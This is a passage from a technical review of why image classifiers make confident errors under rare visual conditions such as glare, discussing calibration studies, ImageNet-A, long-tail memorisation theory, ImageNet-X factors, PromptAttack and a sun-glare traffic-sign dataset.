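where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are the weights of the two classes in that region and $a_k$ and $a_l$ are their constants. Unless two classes have identical weights, one class will almost always have the largest weighted sum, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is $0.5\alpha + 0.2$, the confidence is 67% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.5% at $\alpha = 10$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches 100%.

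The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values stop at 1, and Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images. To test how much of the effect remains within that limit, they multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the normal range. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images on each of four datasets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median multiplication factor was 8.1. At that factor, clipping sets about 88% of the values in evenly distributed noise to 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks.

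A mostly white picture of noise has strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels, unlike a photograph washed out by severe glare. Glare, shadow and fading mostly weaken the differences between pixels or colours that filters respond to, and a shadow over the whole picture scales its pixel values down rather than up. If the weaker responses also shrink the class scores, confidence should fall, as it did when the scores of 2, 0 and 0 were halved.

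*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' outputs on data like their training data with their outputs on shifted data, including digitally corrupted pictures, sketches and artistic renditions. It measured each shift by how easily a small trained model could tell the two sets apart. The larger the shift, the closer a network's outputs tended to come to the best answer it could give without seeing the image. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, which is about 0.1% for each of ImageNet's evenly represented classes.

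Kang and colleagues found that a network's predictions on unfamiliar images tend toward the class frequencies, and they traced this tendency to the later layers. Unfamiliar images produced patterns that matched the next layer's weights less well, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the network's constants increasingly determined the output. When the team set the signal in a late layer to zero, the constants alone produced nearly the class frequencies. The team also found exceptions, including adversarial images.

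A network can become less confident and yet more overconfident, as when its confidence falls from 80% to 60% while its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Kang and colleagues' result is compatible with the many reports of overconfidence under distribution shift. But it suggests that conditions which only weaken the evidence will seldom produce an answer with 99% confidence. Misleading evidence, such as a yellow shovel, a false edge or a background strongly tied to another class, is a more likely cause of such high confidence.

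### Calibration as images get worse

Ovadia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with 16 types of corruption at five strengths, for 80 altered test sets in total. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruptions got stronger. The median calibration error across the 80 sets was 0.102, and a quarter of the sets had an error of at least 0.164. These figures combine brightness and contrast with noise, blur and other effects, so they do not isolate the conditions closest to glare.

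Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 180 models, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. Calibration again got worse under corruption, but more slowly for these two designs than for convolutional networks. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. Most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary images and became more overconfident as the images differed more from the training data.

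One family of networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was instead underconfident on ordinary images because its training used label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes. Some corruption could therefore bring the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. Minderer and colleagues argue that this underconfidence is a fixed bias that happens to suit one level of difficulty. The underconfident models of 2025 may look well calibrated under moderate corruption for the same reason.

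Mild image corruption can make a vision-language model's answers more accurate while making the probabilities it assigns to them less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, sometimes found this effect when they gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 types of corruption. They had chosen questions on which corruption changed the models' answers, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is.

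These models can also output a confidence in words, which may not match their internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two for the same answers on degraded images. In both models tested, the internal probabilities contained information about errors that the stated confidence lacked.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) examines confident errors in such models. In a manual review of 1,000 samples, most of these errors came from visual details that the model had misread or invented. In others, prior expectations overrode the image. But the review counted any confidence above 40% as high, so it covers many answers far less certain than the candle's 99.94%.

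### Two kinds of error in ImageNet-A

Accounts of ImageNet-A often describe it as a collection of confident mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not select for confidence in the wrong class. Their filter required that the networks give the correct class no more than 15%. Both of these answers would pass:

| | Correct class | Chosen class | Other 198 classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 10% | 12% | 78% |
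| Confidently wrong | 0.01% | 99.94% | 0.05% |

The first classifier scores its top answer barely above the alternatives, so a system that checked its confidence could easily reject the answer. Only the second resembles the case of the candle labelled a jack-o'-lantern. The filter does not show how many of the 7,500 pictures are of each kind.

In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with and without prior training on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags. The calibration error in the table is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The last column averages the network's accuracy on the 1% of pictures it is most confident about, the top 2%, and so on up to 100%.

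| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 10.2% | 54.5 | 12.3% |
| Same design, Instagram first | 45.4% | 26.8 | 66.3% |
| Largest version, Instagram first | 61.0% | 17.6 | 82.4% |

This kind of error is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the first network's average confidence was at most 10.2 + 54.5, or about 65%. No single gap can exceed 100 points, so the average gap was at least 30 points. If the network was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was therefore between 40% and 65%. That is far too high for a network that is wrong nine times in ten, but far below 99.94%.

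Some of this overconfidence comes from how the pictures were chosen. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 answers at 80% confidence, about 2,000 will be wrong. Someone who collects only those errors will find 80% confidence and zero accuracy. The same effect partly applies to networks that share ResNet-50's mistakes. The candle does not prove poor calibration by itself, because well-calibrated answers at 99.94% confidence are still wrong six times in 10,000, and the team searched a very large number of photographs.

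Orhan's first two networks differ only in their training data, so the extra pictures must have caused the improvement. But accuracy rose by 35 points while the calibration error fell by 28 points, so most or all of the better calibration may have come from the network being right more often. Minderer and colleagues found that more training data had no consistent effect on calibration for ordinary ImageNet pictures. For one small network, the calibration error after a standard correction was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million training images.

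The calibration appendix of the ImageNet-A paper contains the picture that a network labelled "banana" until the team changed its colours. The caption describes the confidence as high but gives no number. The original colours caused the error, but they need not have been rare in training. Yellow is presumably common in ImageNet's pictures of bananas, so the colour was familiar evidence for the wrong class.

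### Unknown unknowns

Researchers who study how to find a model's faults call confident errors "unknown unknowns" because they come without the warning that low confidence gives. Errors made with low confidence are called "known unknowns."

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find such errors in classifiers that judged web pages, for example on whether a page contained hate speech. Participants submitted pages they expected a classifier to get wrong, and earned more the further its estimate was from the truth. They found more errors than standard sampling did, and many more confident ones. The errors also tended to form coherent groups that the model had missed completely, so they were systematic in the sense used for images.

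*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) links confident errors to gaps in the training data. In its main example, all the dogs in the training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. A classifier can then separate the two by colour alone, and will confidently label a white dog a cat. To find such errors, the paper's method sorts a model's confident answers into groups of similar items and asks a person to check a few from each. It then directs more of the remaining checks to groups where errors have turned up. The experiments covered errors from biased training data, so they show that such gaps can cause confident mistakes but don't measure what share of all confident mistakes they cause.

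Such a classifier can even be well calibrated. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would label every picture with a land background "landbird" at 98.4% confidence, and 98.4% of those labels would be correct. It would be perfectly calibrated on these pictures, yet it would misclassify every waterbird on land at 98.4% confidence.

High confidence in a wrong answer comes from a rare combination of class and visual condition. Glare that is equally rare in every class may well make a classifier inaccurate, but it doesn't favour any label. If the resulting errors are confident, something else must explain it, such as a shape in the glare that resembles part of another object.

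### Temperature scaling, ensembles and abstention

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 3 turns scores of 6, 0 and 0 into 2, 0 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 99.5% to 79%. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label. Engineers choose the temperature that works best on a set of labelled images, which are usually ordinary ones.

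An ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. It averages their probabilities. If three networks look at the swimming alligator and each gives 90% to a different label, no label gets much more than 30% on average. Dropout gives a cheaper variety of opinions by running one network many times with randomly chosen values switched off. Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on the 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet:

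| Method | Lower quartile of calibration error | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less than an ensemble did when the corruption was strong. It applies the same temperature to every image, so it cannot separate glare pictures from ordinary ones with the same scores. In the example of 1,000 answers at 90%, no adjustment based on confidence alone can suit both groups. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* also reports a negative result for temperature scaling, explaining that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a signal where there is none.

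The ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. In tests on CIFAR-10, five networks gave most of the benefit, though they need about five times the computation of one. An ensemble lowers confidence only where its members disagree. If all of them have learned to treat a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird, averaging will leave the confidence high.

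Hein and colleagues instead changed the training by adding noise images and penalising confident answers on them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On pictures of house numbers, confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other kinds of objects. A photograph with glare resembles an ordinary photograph much more than noise does, so this training may not help with glare either.

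A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, giving no answer and perhaps passing the picture to a person. The right confidence threshold depends on the rewards and penalties for each outcome. Kang and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At confidence $p$, answering has an expected reward of $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 80%. A classifier that is 85% confident but only 40% accurate under glare would therefore answer, because its calculated reward is 0.25 per picture, but its actual reward would average −2.0.

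Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these rewards directly. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored the image would predict a reward of −3.5 for any answer and 0 for abstaining. Unfamiliar images push the outputs towards these values, so the network abstains more often. This worked well on several kinds of shifted data, but it depends on the network's signal weakening, which a misleading cue may prevent.

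Higher accuracy often helps more than better calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with a calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty even when the system declined to classify up to 70% of the images.

In Orhan's test, abstention raised the ImageNet-only network's average accuracy only from 10.2% to 12.3%. There would have been no gain if the network's confidence had been unrelated to whether it was right. For the same design with Instagram training, abstention raised the average from 45.4% to 66.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ImageNet-only network, because the filter for ImageNet-A had removed the pictures that similar networks classified correctly, including those they were most confident about.

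## Whether rarer conditions have more errors

If rarity causes errors, rarer conditions should tend to have higher error rates. This pattern appears when "rare" refers to a kind of object, such as an obscure bird. There is less evidence for visual conditions, and the most detailed counts include equally rare conditions with very different error rates.

### Feldman's long-tail theory

Networks usually fit almost all their training images, including odd and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why this can be useful, and the explanation is also the best theoretical case for expecting more errors under rare conditions. The argument has five steps:

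1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds in close-up, among leaves or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare.
2. A network is unlikely to label a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one picture from it.
3. In a training set of $n$ images, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
4. Some of these have a frequency of about $1/n$, so learning the label of the single picture will help with about one in $n$ future pictures. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again.
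5. Nobody can tell the useful pictures from the useless ones on the basis of one example. The useful ones add up to a sizeable share of all images, so the best policy is to learn the label of every single picture, oddities included.

Feldman proved that each such picture a program gets wrong has a price. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, then

$$\text{err} \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m] \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

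$\text{err}$ is the program's expected error on new pictures, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error any program could reach from the same training data, and $m$ is the number of one-off training pictures the trained program mislabels. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training images, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training images, or 8,500, are then the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these images that the program fails to learn adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. Learning none of them would add about 8 percentage points, or about 7 if the program guesses among ten classes and is right a tenth of the time. Even the best program has an error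 rate of about 15%, because some subpopulations never appear in training.

Step 2 assumes something very close to the claim at issue. A network that recognises minivans by day may also recognise them at dusk, even if it never trained on pictures taken at dusk. In the tests with synthetic squares, networks did not do significantly worse on the subgroups that Plumb and colleagues had removed from the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear whether such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

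The theory also concerns subpopulations with one training image or none, which are rarer than most visual conditions. A condition found in 1% of ImageNet's training images appears in about 12,800 of them, or about 13 per class. The theory applies better to narrow combinations, such as a minivan seen from behind in snow and glare.

### Single training images that decide single test images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real photographs. They defined the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ as the difference it makes to the chance of a right answer:

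$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ right} \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ right} \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

Memorisation measures how much training on an image raises the chance that a network labels that image correctly. If networks label an image correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation value is 0.75.

The team trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, because retraining a network once for every omitted image would take millions of runs. For each image, the team could then compare the roughly 1,400 networks trained on it with the roughly 600 that were not.

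About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, partly because the memorised images include mislabelled and useless ones. A review, *SoK* (2023), similarly argues that networks probably memorise every image in the tail, but that not every such image helps them classify a test image.

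The more specific prediction is that a single atypical training image should determine how a classifier labels a similar test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. Of these test images, 1,298 depended on just one training image.

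They tested the effect of removing such images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in which they had found 1,015 pairs. Without the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 linked test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and the linked images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

Some of the pairs are artefacts, since influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in one series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike without belonging to the same series.

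The experiment shows that step 2 holds for some photographs, but these account for only a small part of the errors on ImageNet. The 1,462 test images make up 2.9% of the total, while ResNet-50 gets about 24% wrong. If accuracy on those images fell by 30 points without their training partners, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. The count leaves out weaker influences, which could add to this. The team did not record what each pair had in common, so nobody knows how many pairs share a visual condition rather than, say, an unusual model of bobsled.

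Networks seem to accommodate atypical images in the earlier layers, which compute the features. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, on top of a network that had already seen all the images, the number of training images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. This result is what one would expect if a scarce condition causes errors by leaving the network without suitable filters. Such filters may also be useful beyond near-copies of the training image, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations of features.

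### How often a concept appears in web data

Researchers can estimate how often a concept occurred in a CLIP model's training data by searching the captions. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

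Across 17 classification datasets, CLIP's accuracy rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency is therefore associated with the same gain, $b$. If $b$ is 10 points, a concept with 10,000 pictures scores 10 points higher than one with 1,000, but scoring another 10 points higher requires 100,000 pictures.

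Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data are more likely to contain near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To check, the team took a collection of 200 million training pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate, but it still did better on concepts that were more common in its training data. The same was true of models trained entirely on 30 million generated pictures, which had a different mix of concepts.

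Udandarao and colleagues then collected 130,000 test photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for the more capable models.

This is good evidence that models make more errors on rare classes, but some of the gap may have other causes. Rare concepts are often narrow, and a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a candle is from a shovel. The trend is also smooth because it averages many concepts at each frequency, which hides exceptions. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same trend in ImageNet's classes, averaged in groups of 40, but accuracy was still low on some frequent classes. Its training method, which shows the model rare concepts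 more often, raised accuracy on rare classes above that of a standard model trained on twice as many samples, with almost no loss of accuracy on common ones. This suggests that frequency itself matters, not only the difficulty of rare concepts.

Researchers have found related patterns for combinations of objects and for emotions. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of objects' separate frequencies to predict how well CLIP matched pictures to captions, even for new combinations of those objects. For objects with 1,000,000 and 100 training pictures, the mean is 10,000, so one rare object considerably lowers the expected performance. Qu and Xie found that the penalty for unusual pairs was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points in the smallest of four models and 13.4 in the largest. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) relates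 the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on each emotion to how often its name occurs in English and Chinese books. This is weak evidence about training images, because books are a poor guide to what people photograph.

Even captions can mislead about how common a condition is, because people tend to mention what is unusual. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that people are more likely to write "green banana" than "yellow banana", although most photographed bananas are presumably yellow. Models nevertheless handle rare pairs of object and colour well, because black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse. A network might also learn from other classes to cope with conditions that change every object in a similar way, such as glare that brightens the whole image.

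### Camera settings and exposure

Exposure is one of the few visual conditions whose distribution in training data researchers have tried to measure directly. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) read the camera settings stored with the images in 13 large collections. Only about 45 million of 980 million downloaded images recorded the aperture, shutter speed and sensitivity. Those settings were concentrated at a few common values, with long tails. Cameras had chosen the settings automatically for 50% to 80% of the pictures, so most pictures were probably well exposed.

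The team then photographed everyday objects, such as cups and keyboards, on a plain grey cloth under two levels of light. They used hundreds of combinations of settings and took 37,558 pictures. All 23 classifiers were most accurate within about two stops of the best exposure, where one stop doubles or halves the light. Beyond that range, accuracy fell more for dark pictures than for bright ones.

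The correlation between rare exposures and errors is therefore real, but exposure also determines how much of the object is visible. The team discarded only pictures in which more than 95% of the pixels were fully black or white, so many of the rest may have had little detail. Accuracy would probably drop at extreme exposures even if such pictures were common in training.

An accidental result of the same test separates the two causes better. Most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009, so its pictures of mobile phones mainly show old designs. Most of the classifiers did badly on modern phones, and only CLIP models without further training on ImageNet recognised them. The phones were in plain view, so missing examples can explain these errors but missing detail can't. However, a new design of phone is a new kind of object rather than a visual condition.

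### Sixteen factors in ImageNet-X

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) contains the most detailed comparison of visual conditions and errors in ordinary photographs. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and 12,000 of its training images, with three typical pictures of the same class. They ticked whichever of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, colour or brighter lighting, and described the difference in words. A program then chose the ticked factor closest to that description as the image's main factor.

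Idrissi and colleagues used these main factors to study the errors of more than 2,200 models. For each factor, they calculated each model's error ratio, which is 1 if the factor makes no difference. Models had very similar weaknesses, whatever their design or training method. Texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and objects partly hidden by others had the highest ratios. A vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for these three factors, so it misclassified about a third of the images they affected. For ResNet-50, the ratio for texture was about 2.5.

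The counts support the rarity explanation less than they first appear to. Pose, background, colour and pattern are by far the most common main factors, and models do well on all four. But these factors cover 91% of the images that have a main factor, so they largely determine the overall error rate. Even if the error ratio on the remaining 9% were 2, the average ratio on the common four would still be 0.9.

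The fairer test is to compare rare factors with each other. The table pairs factors that occur about equally often as the main factor:

| Models do well | Validation images | Training images | Models do badly | Validation images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial view | 640 | 118 | Subcategory | 586 | 128 |
| Larger object | 151 | 35 | Texture | 283 | 93 |
| Darker | 123 | 26 | Hidden by another object | 80 | 17 |
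| Brighter | 45 | 4 | Multiple objects | 41 | 5 |

In each row, models do well on one factor and badly on the other, though the error rates would be similar if rarity determined them. Texture is even harder than larger objects despite being more common. The contrast in the last row is greater if one counts every factor annotators ticked, not just the main one. They ticked "multiple objects", the harder factor, for 1,837 validation images and 462 training images, but "brighter" for only 95 and 7.

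### How much the ImageNet-X counts can prove

The rarest factors have too few images for precise figures. At 80% accuracy, 45 images give a margin of about 12 points either way, so the true error ratio for "brighter" could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Testing thousands of models does not reduce this margin, because they are all tested on the same 45 images. The results for darker images are inconsistent. Idrissi and colleagues list "darker" among the factors that most models handle well, but in their closer analysis of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, it appeared more often among the errors. The finding for texture is firmer, since a proportion of one third, measured on 283 images, has a margin of only five or six points.

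The choice of typical pictures also biases the comparison. For each class, the team chose the correctly labelled images on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, so "brighter" means brighter than these. If they were all taken in strong sunlight, annotators would have no reason to mark another sunlit picture as brighter. Only one person annotated each image, apart from a quality check on a subset, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

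Some of the excess error may come from mistakes in the labels. When the team compared ImageNet's labels with a later, corrected set, the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where models did worst.

Glare is not one of the factors. "Brighter" describes the overall lighting, and a photograph can be bright without stray light or clipped pixels. "Colour" refers to an unusual object colour, not a faded one, and clutter is split among "background", "multiple objects" and "smaller objects". The comparison is strong evidence against a general rule that equally rare conditions have equal error rates, but it does not establish the error rate under glare.

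The rarity explanation concerns the training images, of which the team annotated less than 1%. They write that the factors are similarly distributed in the training and validation images, and cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.01 as confirmation. A p-value that low would mean that the distributions differ, and the paper's counts show that they do. Pattern is the main factor in 12.9% of the validation images that have one, but in 22.5% of the training images. This difference alone adds about 560 to the chi-squared statistic, and a total of 31 would be enough to reject a match at the 0.01 level. The difference may come from the annotation form rather than the photographs, because annotators used a slightly different form for the training images. It has little effect on the table above, since most of the rare factors there have similar shares in both sets.

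### Side effects of data augmentation

Idrissi and colleagues also varied the training. They trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with different strengths of three kinds of data augmentation and changed nothing else but the random seed. Each kind improved the error ratio for the factors it resembles, but made the ratio worse for others:

| Augmentation | Better error ratio | Worse error ratio |
|---|---|---|
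| Random crops | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory |
| Random changes of colour and brightness | Colour, darker, larger object | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

The benefit from changing colours and brightness fits the rarity explanation, since these changes expose the network to more unusual colours and light levels during training. The side effects of cropping are less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's main text lists subcategory while a caption lists smaller objects and backgrounds.

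The team found these side effects surprising, but some of them follow from how the error ratios are calculated. Weighted by the number of images, the ratios must average about 1, so lowering the ratio for one factor raises it for at least one other. Suppose a network is wrong on 24% of all images, and unusual colour is the main factor in 13% of them. If augmentation cuts the error on those from 24% to 20%, the overall error falls to 23.5%. The ratio for pose then rises from 1.00 to 1.02, even if the network makes no more errors on unusual poses. Error rates for each factor before and after augmentation would show how much real harm it did.

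### Generating subgroups that test sets lack

Ordinary test sets can't cover narrow combinations of conditions. Metzen and colleagues describe a minivan by 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, with a neutral value included for some of these attributes. That makes 18,720 subgroups, nearly all of which must be missing from ImageNet's 50 validation images of minivans.

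Their method, PromptAttack, generates the missing pictures. It turns each subgroup into a short description, such as a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, and gives this to Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. It then estimates each subgroup's excess error from how little probability a classifier gives to "minivan" on a typical picture, and ranks the subgroups by this estimate. To save time, they tested only 1,230 subgroups, chosen so that every combination of any three properties appeared at least once, with 16 pictures for each subgroup.

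Each subgroup has to be requested by name because image generators rarely produce some subgroups otherwise. When the team requested 40,000 pictures of "a car" without further details, some of the 100 combinations of colour, background and car type hardly ever appeared. When they requested each combination in turn, all 100 appeared, and about 89% of the pictures matched the request according to CLIP.

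The orange minivan shows why combinations matter. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, still recognised the minivans when Metzen and colleagues changed only one property at a time. When they changed all the properties together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowplows. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in front of snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the plough, which would tell the two apart. If so, the error comes from a rare combination, as with waterbirds on land, but the team did not count how many such pictures were in the training data.

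Rarity alone also can't explain the differences between the five networks, since they were all trained on ImageNet. The same description was the strongest trigger for "snowplow" in three of them. The minivans that ResNet-50 most often confused with snowplows were large black ones on snowy streets, while for ConvNeXt-B they were huge purple ones in snowy fields.

Three of the networks had their worst error on a description that doesn't sound rare, a front view of a minivan on a sunny day with people behind it. ResNet-50 typically gave "minivan" a probability of only 40% on these pictures. ViT-B/16 gave it at least 72%, so some of the failure was avoidable. However, many of the pictures contained no people, so it is hard to say what caused the errors.

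### False alarms and a test with planted errors

A generated picture may not match its description. If Stable Diffusion draws a pickup instead of a minivan, PromptAttack will count a classifier's correct answer of "pickup" as an error. PromptAttack reduces this risk by giving the word "minivan" extra weight in the description and by using the median result, which a few bad pictures cannot change much. But if most of the pictures for a subgroup are wrong, only a person looking at them can reliably detect the false alarm.

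Prompts for lighting conditions can also produce the wrong images. When prompted for "lightning", the generator usually produced a well-lit scene instead of a storm. Anyone using the method to study glare would have to check that the images contained it.

To test whether PromptAttack can locate a known fault, Metzen and colleagues planted one in a CLIP-based classifier that separates cars from trucks. They made it likely to label cars with a particular colour, background and body type as trucks, and repeated this for 20 combinations. With 16 or more pictures per subgroup, the method ranked the planted combination at or near the top of 100. It did much worse with two later versions of Stable Diffusion, partly because an object's colour also appeared in the background. This test is probably easier than finding a real fault, because the team planted the faults with almost the same words they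 used to request the pictures.

They also searched a large web collection for real photographs that matched the orange minivan in the snow, and kept 16. VGG16 and ResNet-50 labelled eight of these as snowplows, which supports the finding from the generated pictures. ConvNeXt-B labelled six as snowplows, although it had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is large enough to show that a classifier that does well on generated pictures may still fail on real ones.

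### Searching for clusters of errors

Other methods look for groups of errors in an existing set of labelled photographs, without a list of conditions. The Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, uses the values in a network's last hidden layer, where similar pictures tend to lie close together. If $x_i$ is the position of picture $i$ in that space and $\ell_i$ its loss, the method looks for the centre $\mu$ and the width setting $\tau$ that give

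$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \qquad k_i = \max\!\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right) \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

The weight $k_i$ is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. The minimum total weight $S$ prevents the search from selecting just a few pictures with very high losses. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses there and searches again.

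This method can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, but it can't find a subgroup that is missing from the photographs, and it overlooks small subgroups. For images, the team set $S$ to 2% of the collection, which is 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The ImageNet-X annotators ticked "brighter" for only 95 of the 50,000, so a search of that size could not isolate them even if a network failed on every one.

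D'Eon and colleagues do not measure rarity in The Spotlight, but they tested gender prediction on FairFace, a collection with about equal numbers of faces from seven racial groups. One region with high losses consisted of Black faces in poor light, and another consisted of Asian faces. Neither racial group was rare in the collection, so a low share of training images for the group as a whole cannot have caused these errors. Black faces in poor light may still have been rare, but the team did not count them.

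## Whether training on a condition removes its errors

Rare conditions such as extreme exposures can also hide the object, so a correlation between rarity and error doesn't show whether the errors come from the rarity or from the hidden object. Changing only the condition's share of the training data separates these two causes.

In the ideal experiment, a researcher photographs 100,000 scenes twice with the same camera, once with the sun shining into the lens and once with the lens shaded. Two training sets each contain one picture of every scene. One set uses the glare version for 1% of the scenes in each class and the other for 50%, so only the share of glare differs. The researcher trains the same network on each set several times, starting from different random weights, and tests it on new pictures with glare.

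Let $e(p)$ be the error rate on those test pictures after training with a glare share of $p$, and $R_B$ the irreducible error. The excess error at 1% then splits in two:

$$e(0.01) - R_B = \big[e(0.01) - e(0.5)\big] + \big[e(0.5) - R_B\big]$$

Training on more images with glare removes part of a classifier's excess error on them, which is its error above the irreducible rate. The rest remains even when glare is common in training, so rarity can't explain it. If the error falls from 30% to 12% and the irreducible error is 5%, rarity accounts for 18 of the 25 percentage points of excess error.

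Experiments can come close to this design when a program adds the condition to existing pictures. With real sunlight, other things usually change too.

### Traffic signs in sun glare

*GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on real sun glare. The team recorded about 40 hours of dashboard video around Orlando, Florida, and saved 2,157 pictures that contain both a traffic sign and sun glare, covering 41 kinds of sign. They trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA, an older collection of American signs without strong sun glare; on the glare pictures; and on both. They then tested all of them on glare pictures not used in training.

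The score is mean average precision, or mAP, which combines precision and recall. For each kind of sign, a program sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list, computing recall and precision after each box. Suppose the test contains two stop signs and the detector draws three boxes, of which the first and third are correct:

| Boxes counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
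| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. This detector finds the first half of the signs at a precision of 100% and the second half at 67%, so its average precision is about 83%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all kinds of sign.

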